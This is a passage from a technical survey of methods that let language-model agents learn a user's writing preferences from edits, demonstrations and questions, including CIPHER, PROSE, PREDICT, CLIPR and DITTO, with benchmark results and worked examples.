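Some later systems record more about each edit than a phrase about style. *DoubleAgents*, the system for outreach emails, also lets users edit its plans for whom to contact. It prompts the language model for a brief description of the change and the situation, but not for a motive. In its example, the user removed Tracy and Jack from a plan but kept others, such as Tanya and Adam, who are both faculty members. This record suggests that the user wanted to contact only faculty, but the agent can still adopt a different explanation if a later edit supports one.

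*Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) describes a video-editing system that records each preference as a comparison. An entry contains the effect the user wanted, the type of choice (such as composition or camera movement), the two options and the one she preferred. The system collects these entries from her edits and from changes she reverses, and it combines evidence for and against each preference across sessions. CIPHER's memory has no way to mark evidence as opposing a preference. If the analyst moved the recommendation up in one note and down in the next, CIPHER would store two phrases and leave the contradiction for the merging step to handle.

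### PROSE and the effect of better prompts

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared their own method, PROSE, with CIPHER in 2025. PROSE builds on ideas the same team had tried in PREDICT. After the model first infers a preference, PROSE writes a new draft from it, compares the draft with the user's text and revises the preference, repeating this up to five times. It then discards any part that the user's earlier texts don't support. PROSE also includes the preferences inferred so far in the prompt and instructs the model to make the fewest possible changes to them, so the agent doesn't have to infer them again.

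The researchers report a 33% improvement over CIPHER. They measured it on PLUME, their own set of summary and email tasks, where the agent learns from texts the user writes independently. They had to adapt CIPHER to work without edits, so this was not the setting for which it was designed. A language model scored each text on how well it followed the user's true preferences. On a scale where an agent with no preferences gets 0% and the oracle gets 100%, the averages over four language models were:

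| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER | 40% |
| CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts | 61% |
| PROSE | 73% |
| Past texts as examples | 84% |

Rewriting the prompts accounted for 21 of the 33 points between CIPHER and PROSE, and the extra steps accounted for the other 12. The length of the preferences partly explains why the prompts mattered more. With GPT-4o on summaries, CIPHER's preferences averaged 61 characters, while the true ones averaged 121. The same procedure with PROSE's prompts produced preferences of 314 characters. Even a model that understands the edit well can hardly fit four separate preferences into 61 characters.

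A better model doesn't necessarily improve CIPHER, which also affects how far the 2024 results still apply. In the PLUME tests, CIPHER scored lower with GPT-4o than with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. PROSE did best with GPT-4o, slightly outperforming the examples that had beaten it on average. CIPHER's low scores therefore seem to reflect its instructions at least as much as the models' ability.

PROSE's advantage was less consistent on the original PRELUDE tasks. In this rerun, the researchers told every agent which source each document came from, so retrieval could no longer fail. For summaries, the edit distance was 108 without learning, 34 with CIPHER using five retrieved preferences, 9 with PROSE and 1 with the oracle. The standard errors were about 20 for CIPHER and 9 for PROSE, so the size of the gain is uncertain. For emails, PROSE did not improve on CIPHER, with an edit distance of 14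 compared with 12 for CIPHER's better version.

Because of its extra steps, PROSE also used about six times as many tokens as CIPHER's procedure with the same prompts. Rewriting the prompts is therefore the obvious first step for someone who wants to improve an agent like CIPHER without using many more tokens.

### Training on the edits instead

Misra and colleagues, who include two of CIPHER's authors, used the same two tasks but trained the agent's weights on edits instead of inferring written preferences. The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, and Qwen 3 32B simulated the user. CIPHER started with no edits and learned over 200 rounds, whereas this agent trained on 20,000 simulated interactions for summaries and 10,000 for emails before a test of 200 rounds.

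One version learned to imitate the edited texts. Another used direct preference optimisation to make the edited text more likely relative to the draft, and a third combined the two methods. The researchers trained with both a "strong" user, who enforced every preference for a document, and a "weak" user, who enforced only a few each time, but they always tested with the strong user.

The results for summaries, as edit distance divided by the length of the draft, were:

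| Training method | Trained on strong user's edits | Trained on weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked fairly well when the edits were complete but hardly at all when they were partial, because the model also learned to copy the faults the weak user had left in. Combining the methods worked much better for summaries but had no such advantage for emails, where it did worse than preference training alone with the weak user's edits (0.49 against 0.34).

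These figures show that an agent trained on many more edits can still apply the wrong preference. In one failure, the trained agent summarised a paper about drug development as questions and answers, although the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis for that source. The figures don't show whether training beats written preferences, because the agent, the simulated user and the measure of editing effort all differ from those in the CIPHER experiment.

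Partial edits would probably cause trouble for CIPHER as well. If the analyst fixed the order of one note and the hedging of the next, each stored phrase would cover only the change she made that day. The merging step keeps what most phrases have in common, so it would tend to drop the preferences she enforces least often, even if she holds them just as firmly.

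## How can an inferred rule be tested and corrected before it is used?

CIPHER stores the model's first explanation of an edit without checking it. The agent could check it immediately by redoing the old task under the new rule and comparing the result with the analyst's version. PREDICT (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2024) does this and then tests the rule against the analyst's other work.

### PREDICT's three steps

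PREDICT starts from two versions of the same piece of work, one by the agent and one by the user.

1. If the versions differ, a language model revises the agent's rules to explain the difference. The agent redoes the task under the revised rules, and the model compares the new attempt with the user's version. PREDICT repeats this at most three times and stops early if the versions match.
2. The model splits compound preferences into components. For example, it would separate a preference for conditional phrasing with emojis into "write using conditional expressions" and "use emojis".
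3. The model checks each component against the user's earlier texts. It chooses one of five verdicts for each text, from "strongly contradicts" (−2) through "neutral" (0) to "strongly confirms" (+2). PREDICT drops a component whose mean score is below 0.25, but only after checking at least two texts, so that one odd verdict can't remove a correct rule.

Before the next task, PREDICT retrieves up to five related examples and merges the preference components stored with them. Merging made CIPHER's phrases vaguer, but PREDICT's prompt instructs the model to remove repetition and keep each preference's "original level of specificity".

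### One rule through all three steps

Suppose the analyst's agent has no rules when it drafts the pilot note. Its draft ends with the recommendation and includes the phrase "might cost". After comparing the draft with her version, the model proposes the rule "Open with the recommendation and write confidently."

The agent redoes the note. The recommendation moves to the top, but "might cost" is still there, because "write confidently" is too vague to exclude it. The model revises the rule to "Open with the recommendation and never hedge." The next attempt matches the analyst's version, so the model stops refining the rule.

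Refinement has made a vague rule precise, but also too broad. The pilot note can't reveal this, because it contains nothing that she would want hedged. Her other notes can. The model splits the rule in two and checks each half against three of them, with these invented scores:

| Component | Bus lanes | Cycling background | Flood forecasts | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open with the recommendation | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | Kept |
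| Never hedge | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Dropped |

The cycling and flood notes contain no recommendations, so they provide no evidence about where one should go. The flood note hedges in nearly every line, which is enough to rule out "never hedge". Splitting the rule let the model drop this faulty half and keep the sound one.

But averaging is a lenient test for a rule containing "never". If the model had rated the cycling note as somewhat confirming "never hedge", the mean would have been 0.33 and the rule would have passed despite a clear counterexample.

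Validation also cannot repair a rule. The analyst wants costs stated plainly in a note requesting a decision, but once PREDICT drops "never hedge", the agent has no rule about costs. The refinement step could add the missing condition later, but its prompt instructs the model not to "qualify, dilute, or soften" existing preferences. This instruction keeps rules from becoming vague but also discourages exceptions such as "unless the figures are in dispute".

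PROSE has a similar checking step, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report a case in which it discarded something useful. The model had inferred the preference "use rhetorical questions sparingly" for a simulated user who liked rhetorical questions and used them often. Because the user's texts contradicted the preference, PROSE dropped the whole component, although only "sparingly" was wrong.

Other systems try to repair a doubtful rule. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes PREFINE, in which a verifier rejects weak hypotheses and prompts for better ones. As evidence about a user accumulated, the share of hypotheses that the verifier accepted at the first attempt rose from 39% to about 74%, and the share accepted after revision rose from 84% to 95%. In a manual review of 575 rejected attempts, 64.4% had too little evidence behind them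 or were too specific. An agent would have to catch the same faults in "Give the cost as £430,000", although a hypothesis can pass the verifier and still be false.

*HyperTrace* (2026) describes a system that stores several hypotheses and changes their weights as evidence arrives. With such a system, the analyst's agent could keep both "never hedge" and "state costs plainly when asking for a decision" until a note like the flood forecast helped show which one fit better.

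### A grid world and a writing test

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PREDICT in two settings. The simpler one, PICK UP, is a five-by-five grid containing seven coloured shapes. Each simulated user likes one colour and one shape, dislikes another of each, and collects objects on the way to a goal. An object scores +1 for each liked attribute and −1 for each disliked one.

Even this small world produces misleading evidence. In one example, a user who likes yellow and circles collects a yellow triangle, a blue circle and a green pentagon. The user is neutral about the pentagon and collects it only because it lies on the shortest route. The model receives a list of the objects but not the route, so it could easily infer that the user likes pentagons. PREDICT therefore needs three checks in PICK UP before it drops a rule.

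PLUME is a writing test in which GPT-4o plays the user and writes its own summaries and emails. The agent knows which user it is writing for and sees five texts from each user.

The researchers gave every user four preferences. For news article summaries, these were a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands in place of "and", and the style of a children's book. They tried to avoid preferences that overlap or that a model would satisfy without being told. A language model rated each text on each of the four preferences from −2 to +2, and the text's score is the mean of those ratings.

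This design makes differences between methods easier to see. On emails, the oracle scored 2.91 points more than an agent without preferences, compared with 0.62 on the original PRELUDE emails. But the preferences are rather strange. One user wants emails that are blatantly sarcastic, full of hyperbole and in the third person. A model can probably detect such traits more easily than the analyst's habit of removing hedges from some notes but not others.

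### How much each step helped

The results use the same scale as PROSE's, from 0 for an agent with no preferences to 100 for the oracle. For summaries, those two agents scored −1.49 and 1.68. PREDICT scored 0.78, which puts it at 100 × (0.78 + 1.49) / (1.68 + 1.49), or about 72. The 9% improvement reported in the paper is nine points on this scale.

The table shows how many points each step added, calculated from the printed scores by comparing PREDICT with a version that lacks the step:

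| Step | Grid world | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | 7.5 | 16.7 | 2.7 |
| Splitting preferences | Not tested | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| Validation | 7.0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

(The paper's prose swaps the validation figures for summaries and emails.)

Refinement added 9.0 points on average, mostly on summaries. Letting the model compare a single attempt by the agent with the user's text contributed only 0.8 of those points. Repeated revision added 4.3, and redoing the task after each revision added another 3.9. The model therefore gained little from comparing the two texts until it could try out an explanation and see what was still wrong.

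Only the gain on summaries is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Refinement raised the summary score from 0.25 to 0.78, with standard deviations below 0.1. Most of the gains from validation were no larger than about one standard deviation, with five runs for each version.

PROSE's results follow the same pattern, with refinement adding 14.8 points and validation adding 1.7. In the logs, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that validation removed components such as "be concise and direct", which the model would have followed anyway, and "include personal details about characters", which had no effect on later documents without characters. Removing these saves tokens but hardly changes the text, which helps to explain the small gain from validation.

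PLUME may also understate the value of validation. Each of its users has one fixed set of preferences that applies to every document the agent sees, so a rule like "never hedge" would never be applied to an exception such as a flood note. The analyst's preferences vary between notes, so an overly broad rule would do her more harm.

Splitting preferences into components barely changed the average score but made results more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 0.13 to 0.06 on summaries and from 0.28 to 0.10 on emails. The order of the components also affected performance. While developing PROSE, the researchers tried sorting them by length instead of keeping the model's original order, and performance fell by 11% on average.

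PROSE, with its checking, used about six times as many tokens as CIPHER's procedure with the same prompts. Each retry requires a revision and a new draft, and validation requires a separate verdict for each component and text, so six components and five texts require 30 verdicts. PROSE scored 9.3 points higher than CIPHER's procedure with the same prompts across the three tasks. On the writing tasks, it scored 41.0 points higher than CIPHER with its own prompts, but about 31 of those points came from PROSE's better prompts.

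### Rules compared with examples

The agent could also skip the rules and put the user's past texts straight into the prompt. With GPT-4o in 2024, the scores on PLUME were:

| What the agent received | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| PREDICT's rules | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Past texts as examples | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Rules and examples | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| True preferences (oracle) | 1.68 | 1.84 |

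Examples worked better than rules for summaries and equally well for emails, but using both together worked better than using either alone. Every user in the summary task had a preference about format, which examples convey better than rules.

In the PROSE logs, the model wrote five versions of the rules for a user who wanted a tweet. It added hashtags, limited the emojis, brought them back and then asked for fewer, but it never wrote that the text should read like a tweet.

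For another user, the model did identify a podcast format in the second version of its rules. It kept adding details, and by the fifth version the rules called for episode titles "evoking transformation and mystery". That phrase may have described the text the model was given, but the user had no such preference.

A written rule can convey a format once someone finds the right words. The oracle, which received "write in the style of a tweet" as a written preference, scored well above the agent with examples. The difficulty is inferring that phrase from the finished text. A tone is probably easier to infer because it runs through the whole text and a short phrase usually describes it, whereas a format consists of many small choices that the model tends to list separately.

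The analyst's departmental template is harder still, because it has no name that a language model would know. Her agent should keep "recommendation first" as a rule and store a sample note with it to show the layout.

### Asking the person

PREDICT can test a rule only against situations that have already come up. If the analyst has never written about disputed figures, none of her notes will show that she would treat them differently, but the agent could ask her.

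*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method that learns rules from a short conversation. It starts with about ten sample requests, each with several possible actions and no indication of which one the user prefers. A language model looks for differences between the actions, such as hot or cold drinks, and generates questions about any that the user's answers haven't settled. When the model judges the answers sufficient, or after ten exchanges, it turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules.

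This last step can introduce errors. In an excerpt from the user study, someone asked for no caffeine after 2 pm, and the resulting rule was to avoid it "after lunch". For anyone who eats lunch at noon, that rule would wrongly exclude coffee at 1 pm.

CLIPR then monitors how often its decisions match what the user wanted. After a batch of decisions with accuracy a, it considers asking another question if

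μ − a > ασ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy over all batches so far. The main experiments set α to 1.5. Suppose the agent gets 9, 8, 9, 9 and then 5 decisions right out of 10. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation about 0.15, so the threshold is 0.23. The last batch is 0.30 below the mean, so CLIPR looks into the problem.

This formula detects a drop in accuracy but not consistently poor work. An agent that got 5 out of 10 right every time would have a difference of zero, so it would never ask the user anything apart from an automatic check after the first batch.

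If the model attributes the drop to a gap in the rules, it asks a question and may propose a revision. CLIPR accepts the revision only if it does at least as well as the old rules on the decisions made since the rules last changed. This test resembles PREDICT's validation, but it evaluates the whole list of rules by the decisions the list produces. The test also requires the right answer to each past decision, so the user has to accept every decision or name the one she wanted. In the main experiments, the researchers took these answers from the test data.

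The researchers tested this safeguard by having a simulated user give misleading answers. CLIPR accepted only 8 of the 33 resulting revisions, but the researchers reported that the gain in accuracy was small.

### How well CLIPR worked

The main tests involved choosing an action for a kitchen robot, finding the right place for household objects, and fetching items according to a fixed ranking, such as Coke before Pepsi. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user:

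| Method | Kitchen | Tidying | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| Examples with the right answers | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| GATE (questions, with the transcript kept) | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| CIPHER, better version | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

Asking the user questions helped most with fetching. Eleven examples can show only a few comparisons between drinks or snacks, but a user can state her ranking in one answer. With tidying, CLIPR still made the wrong choice more than half the time, and its small lead over CIPHER was well within the variation between models.

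CLIPR outperformed GATE, which Hyk and Saisubramanian take as evidence that turning a conversation into rules works better than keeping the transcript. They may be right, but CLIPR also asked follow-up questions when its accuracy fell, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules. CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer model calls than CIPHER, probably in part because it handles ten decisions in a single call.

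The researchers also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five questions about kitchen preferences. On 14 familiar kinds of request, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for CIPHER. On 41 requests in new settings, CLIPR chose correctly 87.3% of the time, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not statistically significant.

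The high scores in new settings are weak evidence that the rules carried over, because the new requests were evidently easier to guess. In a separate run with a simulated user, models with no information about the preferences got 78.7% of the new requests right, compared with 55.4% of the familiar ones.

Participants found that CLIPR took less effort than CIPHER, and 96.7% agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. But choosing a drink from a list is much simpler than writing a briefing note. An agent can count how many drinks it got right, whereas a note has no single correct version to compare against. The analyst's agent would need something like PREDICT's verdicts to decide whether a revised rule still fitted her earlier work.

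### Choosing a question and checking the answer

Each question interrupts the analyst, so the agent should choose its questions carefully. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes prompts that list possible preferences with their probabilities and request the one question that would best clarify them. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter: H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes".

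Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to the rule "recommendation first" and 0.5 to the rule "never hedge". The entropies are 0.29 and 1 bit, so a clear answer about hedging would remove more than three times as much uncertainty. The agent should also consider how much harm a mistake would do. A question about hedging is worth asking if an overconfident flood forecast could mislead a minister, but a misplaced comma does too little harm to justify one.

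But the analyst may not know the answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a simulated shopper looking for a dress. The model gpt-5.2 asked 20 questions, only some of which the shopper could answer, and repeatedly confirmed that she wanted no pockets. It learned quickly once it described actual dresses, because the descriptions brought out preferences she hadn't been able to state. Similarly, the analyst might find it easier to choose between two versions of a paragraph than to explain her policy on hedging.

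People can also be wrong about what they prefer. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices between situations in which they might want help with drafting. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no relationship with their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Systems built on participants' stated preferences predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, compared with 61.3% for systems built on their actual choices.

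The difference is small, and the study concerns when people want help, not how they want a text to read. Still, it is a reason to test stated rules as well as inferred ones. If the analyst answers that she never wants hedging, her agent can check this against the flood note and show her the conflict before saving the rule.

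## What can be learned from a person's finished work?

The notes the analyst wrote before she had an agent show what she actually did, whereas she may be wrong about her own habits when her agent asks. PROSE turns finished texts like these into written rules, while DITTO (Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization) uses the texts to change the model's weights. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) present DITTO in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. It needs fewer than ten demonstrations, whereas they estimate that ordinary fine-tuning takes about a thousand examples. The demonstrations can be texts the analyst wrote from scratch or drafts she edited until she was satisfied.

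### How a few texts become hundreds of comparisons

DITTO assumes that whatever the person wrote is better, by her own standards, than whatever the model writes for the same request. The model can generate as many worse texts as the training needs, so each demonstration yields many ranked pairs without anyone having to rank them. Training runs as follows:

1. The model trains briefly on the demonstrations by imitation (supervised fine-tuning). The researchers stop this step early so that the model doesn't simply memorise the texts. The result is the starting model, π₀.
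2. The current model, πₜ, writes M new texts for each request that has a demonstration.
3. DITTO forms ranked pairs from the demonstrations, these new texts and the texts that earlier versions of the model wrote.
4. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. This produces πₜ₊₁, and the process returns to step 2.

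The pairs follow a single ranking. The demonstrations come first, then the current model's texts, then those of each earlier version, down to π₀.

Suppose the analyst's pilot note is the only demonstration and the model writes two texts per round. After three rounds there are A1 and A2 from π₀, B1 and B2 from π₁, and C1 and C2 from π₂. DITTO can then form 18 pairs:

| Type of pair | Better text | Worse text | Possible pairs | Share of each training batch |
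|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Her note | C1 or C2 | 2 | 70% |
| Replay | Her note | A1, A2, B1 or B2 | 4 | 20% |
| Intermodel | A later version's text | An earlier version's text | 12 | 10% |

With ten texts per round over four rounds, one demonstration gives 640 possible pairs.

The replay pairs discourage the model from returning to phrasing it has already dropped. The intermodel pairs, such as C1 ranked above A1, reward the model for a text that has improved without matching the analyst's note. If her note were the better text in every pair, training would lower the probability of everything except her few notes, and the model could memorise them.

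But nobody checks that C1 is better than A1. In the researchers' tests, performance dropped slightly in the second round before rising again, so some intermodel pairs probably had the worse text labeled as the better one. Intermodel pairs make up only a tenth of each batch, which limits the harm.

### The loss

For each pair, DITTO uses the standard loss for direct preference optimisation:

L = −E[ log σ( α log (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − α log (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

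- x is the request, y_w the better text and y_l the worse one.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to text y.
- π_ref is the model after step 1, which stays fixed as a point of comparison.
- α controls how far the model may move from π_ref. The experiments used 0.05.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over the sampled pairs.

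When training starts, π and π_ref are the same model, so both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then makes the analyst's note e¹⁰ times more likely than it was under π_ref, and C1 less likely by the same factor. The expression inside σ becomes 0.05 × (10 + 10) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. A factor of e¹⁰ is less extreme than it looks, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a note may have hundreds of tokens.

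This formula doesn't identify what makes her note better. Her note and C1 differ almost everywhere, so training makes the opening recommendation more likely, along with the bus routes and the department's template. With several notes on different subjects, only the features they share become more likely with every pair.

Shaikh and colleagues also prove that DITTO can, under some conditions, outperform the person's own demonstrations. Write r for the score she would give a text, r̄ for the average score of her demonstrations, π* for the ideal model and π̂ for the one DITTO produces. J(π*) is the ideal model's average score minus a penalty for differing from π_ref, and D measures how much two models' outputs differ. DITTO is sure to beat the demonstrations if

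J(π*) − r̄ > α D(π̂ ‖ π*) − α D(π̂ ‖ π_ref).

This holds if the analyst's notes could be better, perhaps because she wrote them in a hurry, and if the trained model ends up closer to the ideal than to its starting point. Nobody can check this condition in practice because it depends on scores she never gives. But it shows why DITTO could do better than imitation, which only trains the model to reproduce her notes.

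### Tests on 20 authors

The researchers first tested DITTO on emails and blog posts by ten students and news articles by ten journalists. For each writer, they trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on seven of that person's texts. GPT-4 then compared outputs from two methods at a time and picked the one that more closely resembled a real text by that person. To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers had it distinguish the students' writing from other students' texts on the same subject, and it was right 82% of the time.

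The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over its comparisons with the other methods:

| Method | Model | Emails and blogs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only (zero-shot) | Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Request only (zero-shot) | GPT-4 | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| Author's texts in the prompt (few-shot) | Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| Author's texts in the prompt (few-shot) | GPT-4 | 63.9 | 53.7 |
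| SPIN | Mistral 7B | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 82.5 |

SPIN also ranks a person's texts above the model's own, but it was designed for thousands of demonstrations. It doesn't use replay or intermodel pairs, and it replaces the reference model π_ref after every round.

DITTO came first for nine of the ten journalists but only five of the ten students. On emails and blogs, its lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, repeats the DITTO paper's headline gain of 19 points without an independent test.

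Removing or changing parts of DITTO lowered its win rate in a separate comparison on the students' texts. The full method won 70.1% of the time, compared with 68.1% without intermodel pairs and 63.6% without replay pairs. It won 57.3% of the time when the model wrote all its worse texts at the start instead of writing new ones each round. Replacing π_ref after each round, as SPIN does, lowered the win rate to 45.8%, probably because the model overfitted the demonstrations.

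DITTO learned most from the first few texts. Performance rose by 11.9% from one text to three, and by only 15.4% from one to seven. DITTO also tended to help more when an author's texts resembled one another, with a correlation of 0.42. The analyst would therefore probably do better to train separate models for her briefing notes and her emails.

### The user study

Shaikh and colleagues then recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students familiar with prompting language models. Each chose four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks. Participants could edit or ignore drafts supplied by GPT-4, and they also wrote and refined their own prompts for it.

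For the two remaining tasks, participants saw one email from each of five methods and compared every pair without knowing which method had produced each email. Each participant made ten comparisons per task, for a total of 320, and each method appeared in 128 of them. The win counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Model | Wins out of 128 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
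| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 88 | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | 71 | 55.5% |
| Participant's texts in the prompt (few-shot) | GPT-4 | 66 | 51.6% |
| Participant's own prompt | GPT-4 | 60 | 46.9% |
| Request only (zero-shot) | GPT-4 | 35 | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant, but the 128 comparisons involve only 32 emails per method. Participants compared each email with four others, so one unusually good or bad email could affect four results.

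One participant received a GPT-4 draft recommending the film *Inception* to a friend and replaced it with a breathless account of not understanding *Tenet*. After training on this participant's emails, DITTO wrote about a lentil bolognese in a similarly chatty voice. When GPT-4 was given examples in its prompt for the recipe task, it overdid the style and wrote about a "bomb-diggity recipe".

Not every demonstration was such a complete rewrite. The normalised edit distance between GPT-4's draft and the participant's version averaged 0.43, so some of GPT-4's wording probably survived. DITTO treats the whole edited email as better than Mistral's attempts, including any sentences the participant left unchanged.

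### What the gap to people's own prompts shows

DITTO's win rate was 21.9 points higher than that of the prompts participants wrote themselves. DITTO used finished emails to change the weights of Mistral 7B, while the prompts gave instructions to GPT-4 and left its weights unchanged. Because the two methods differ in several ways, the gap doesn't show that people can't describe how they write.

It is fairer to compare the two methods that gave GPT-4 something from the participant. Instructions won 60 comparisons and example emails won 66, a difference that could easily be chance. The request alone won 35, far fewer than either. So participants could evidently say something useful about what they wanted, and their instructions helped GPT-4 about as much as four of their emails did.

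GPT-4's own habits may explain much of the remaining gap. The researchers found more stock phrases, such as "hope this message finds you well", in GPT-4's emails than in DITTO's, even when the prompt contained the participant's texts. They report that participants found these clichés hard to remove by prompting. A participant could have known exactly which phrases she disliked, said so, and still received them. The study can't distinguish GPT-4 failing to follow participants' rules from participants not knowing their own rules, which a later section discusses. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give the same model both the participant's stated rules and rules inferred from her emails.

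Ranking a model's attempts seems to convey a style more slowly than writing a few examples. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also ranked 500 pairs of emails from Mistral. Training on the 500 rankings did not bring the model close to DITTO's results, because none of Mistral's emails sounded much like the researcher's. Even when the model trained on the four demonstrations before writing the emails to be ranked, it needed more than 500 rankings to match DITTO. This was only one person, but the explanation is plausible. If the model writes only bland notes, the analyst could rank many of them without giving the model an example of the kind she would write.

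### A small model that writes the rules

DITTO gives the analyst a model that writes more like her, but no list of what it learned. Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, also train a model on finished texts, but theirs, which they call a *preference agent*, produces rules. It is small enough to run on a person's own computer, and it writes instructions for a much larger model, whose weights don't change.

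They build the training data from finished texts alone:

1. The large model reduces each text to bullet points, which stand in for the request that might have led to it.
2. The large model writes its own version from those bullet points, without any information about the person's style.
3. It compares its version with the real text and writes rules that would close the gap.
4. The small model trains to produce those rules from the bullet points and details such as the recipient. It doesn't see the finished text.

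When a new request arrives, the small model writes rules for it and the large model follows them. CIPHER retrieves old phrases and merges them, whereas a preference agent writes new rules each time.

The rules can be very specific to one text. For a 40-word email about an updated agreement, the paper prints ten rules that together are several times as long as the email. One rule is to include an apology "like 'Sorry I didn't cc you to start with'", but that sentence comes from the email itself, so the rule would be useless for most other emails. Another sets the length at 50 to 60 words, which is too long, even though the email's words are easy to count. A small model that trains on many such lists may still learn the features that recur in them, such as short sentences and a plain "Thanks" at the end.

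Shashidhar and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the small model and tried three larger models from 2024: Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The texts were emails from Enron employees, Amazon reviews and articles from *The New Yorker*. The review set had 1,500 reviews from each of 15 people, so the method had far more material per person than DITTO. The magazine articles came from 401 authors, so they test whether the agent can learn a house style rather than one person's preferences.

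GPT-4o and human judges chose whichever output better matched the real text. The table shows how often they chose the preference agent's, across all three sets of texts:

| Compared with | GPT-4o chose the preference agent | People chose the preference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| Large model alone | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Large model with a few examples | 62.0% | 73.4% |
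| Small model trained to write the texts itself | 83.9% | 92.2% |
| Preference agent trained without step 2 | 63.4% | 52.0% |

The large gap between the preference agent and the small model trained to write texts itself is weaker evidence for learning rules over training weights than it looks, because a much larger model wrote the preference agent's texts. The judges also complained that the small model invented important details, which is a flaw in any style of writing. A fair test would train the large model directly, but the researchers designed their method for cases where that is too expensive or the provider doesn't allow it.

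The small model's training error also fell lower when it learned rules than when it learned the texts. But lists of rules resemble one another and are easier to predict than magazine articles, so the lower error is weak evidence that rules are easier to learn from. Step 2 may matter less than GPT-4o's judgements suggest, because people chose agents trained with and without it almost equally often.

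A test with five Enron employees gives better evidence that the method learns about individuals. The researchers trained an agent on each person's emails and had every agent write for all five people. Each agent generally did best when writing for the person whose emails it had learned from. If the agents had learned only general advice about writing emails, it would have helped all five people equally.

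### When an edited text is worth imitating

DITTO and preference agents both treat a finished text as a good example of what the person wants. If the text began as an agent's draft, how good an example it is depends on how thoroughly the person edited it. Misra and colleagues analyse when it helps to train on each of the three signals in an edit: the edited text, its ranking above the draft, and the edit cost.

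Imitating people's edited texts works when their edits reach the ideal text. Let γ be the smallest chance, across all drafts, that a user edits a draft into the ideal text. Misra and colleagues prove that editing reduces the distance between the agent's drafts and the ideal to at most 1 − γ times its original value. The edited texts are therefore at most 20% as far from the ideal as the drafts if γ is 0.8, but could still be 90% as far if γ is 0.1. A model that imitates the edited texts keeps this remaining distance, even with more data.

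Learning from the ranking works better when edits are partial, but it fails when the drafts are too similar to show what else the analyst might prefer.

To learn from how much a person edits, a developer would train one model to predict how much editing a draft will need, then train the agent to write drafts that the model predicts will need little. According to the theory, this needs the least data when the amount of editing is easy to predict and the agent already writes good drafts fairly often. The researchers analysed this method but did not run it, because the version in their proofs is hard to implement.

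The main reason to combine methods is that the developer usually doesn't know in advance which kind of editor a user will be. Misra and colleagues try two combinations, one of which adds the imitation and ranking losses together during training. DITTO instead trains briefly by imitation, then learns from ranked pairs.

The other combination trains several models and chooses between them while the person works. For each new request, it picks the model with the lowest value of

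C / N − α √(log t / N),

where C is the total edit cost of that model's drafts so far, N the number of drafts it has written and t the current round. Here α sets how much the agent explores. Suppose one model has averaged a cost of 0.30 over 50 notes, another has averaged 0.35 over 5, and α is 0.1. At round 56 the values are 0.27 and 0.26, so the agent tries the second model again. It has done slightly worse so far, but five notes are too few to rule it out.

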